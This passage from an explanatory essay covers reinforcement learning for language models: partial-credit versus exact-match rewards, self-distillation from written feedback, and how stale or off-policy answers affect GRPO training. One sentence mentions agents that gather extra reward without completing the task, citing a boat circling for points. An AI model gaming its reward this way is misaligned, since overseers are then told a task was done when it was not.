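Partial credit can still help. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool. One version got a reward only for exactly matching the correct answer, and two others also got credit for partial matches. The exact-match version did worst with all three random seeds, even when the researchers counted only exact matches. They suspected that partial credit helps GRPO by making the rewards within a group differ more often, but they did not establish this and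 tested only one model.

Written feedback can carry much more information than a score. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model reviews its own attempt using written feedback, identifies which tokens should have been more or less likely, and trains on those corrections. On reasoning tasks, this method learned from fewer samples than GRPO. It depends on how well the model can use the feedback, and weaker models sometimes did worse with this method than with GRPO.

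The objection is therefore right about RL in general, because giving only one bit of feedback per attempt is a design choice. That limit is harder to avoid in practice, because somebody has to produce the additional feedback. A teacher may not exist for a task at the limit of current ability, and DeepSeek's researchers found it difficult to score the intermediate steps of a solution reliably. Agents can also collect extra rewards without completing the task, as the boat that circled for points did.

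### Sensitivity to stale data

Millidge also tried to explain why RL on language models seems to need such fresh data. DQN learned from a store of a million old frames, but a language model's training can become unstable when the answers come from a slightly older version of the model. He suggested that old data introduces a systematic error. An Atari agent can tolerate this error because it has learned little and its main problem is noise, but the error easily damages the finely tuned weights of a pretrained model.

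Part of the difference comes simply from the type of algorithm. DQN uses Q-learning, which can learn the value of an action no matter which policy chose it. GRPO is a policy gradient method, and its formula assumes that the current model wrote the answers. A3C, a policy gradient method for Atari games, did not train on stored frames either.

Experiments confirm that stale answers usually slow learning. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), Li, Ling and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on answers from earlier versions of itself, varying how many updates old those versions were. Older answers slowed early progress, most clearly at a lag of eight updates. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for every algorithm tested as the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16.

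Developers also often use one program to write answers and another to train on them, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *RLAX* (2025) reports that spikes in this difference coincided with unstable rewards, and that correcting for it made training smoother. The system's main training allowed lags of 16 and 32 updates, so a lag of that size doesn't necessarily ruin training.

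Developers accept some stale answers because waiting for the longest answer in each batch leaves expensive chips idle. Li and colleagues kept generation and training running at the same time, but discarded some of the stalest answers when too many had piled up. Their method matched the results of training on fresh answers and used 47.1% less GPU time.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, went much further and made 1,024 updates before collecting new answers. GRPO's usual limit on changes in probability then blocked much of the useful signal. When they loosened the limit, the model improved quickly at first and then collapsed. They traced the collapse to low-scoring answers containing a token that had already become extremely unlikely. Training kept lowering the probability of the tokens after it, even though the current model would almost never have reached that point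 in the answer.

When Tian and colleagues left such answers out, training became stable. Their method matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of five models and took about a third less time on average. This counts against Millidge's view that stale data is inherently destructive for a pretrained model, since most of the old answers were still useful once the harmful ones were left out.
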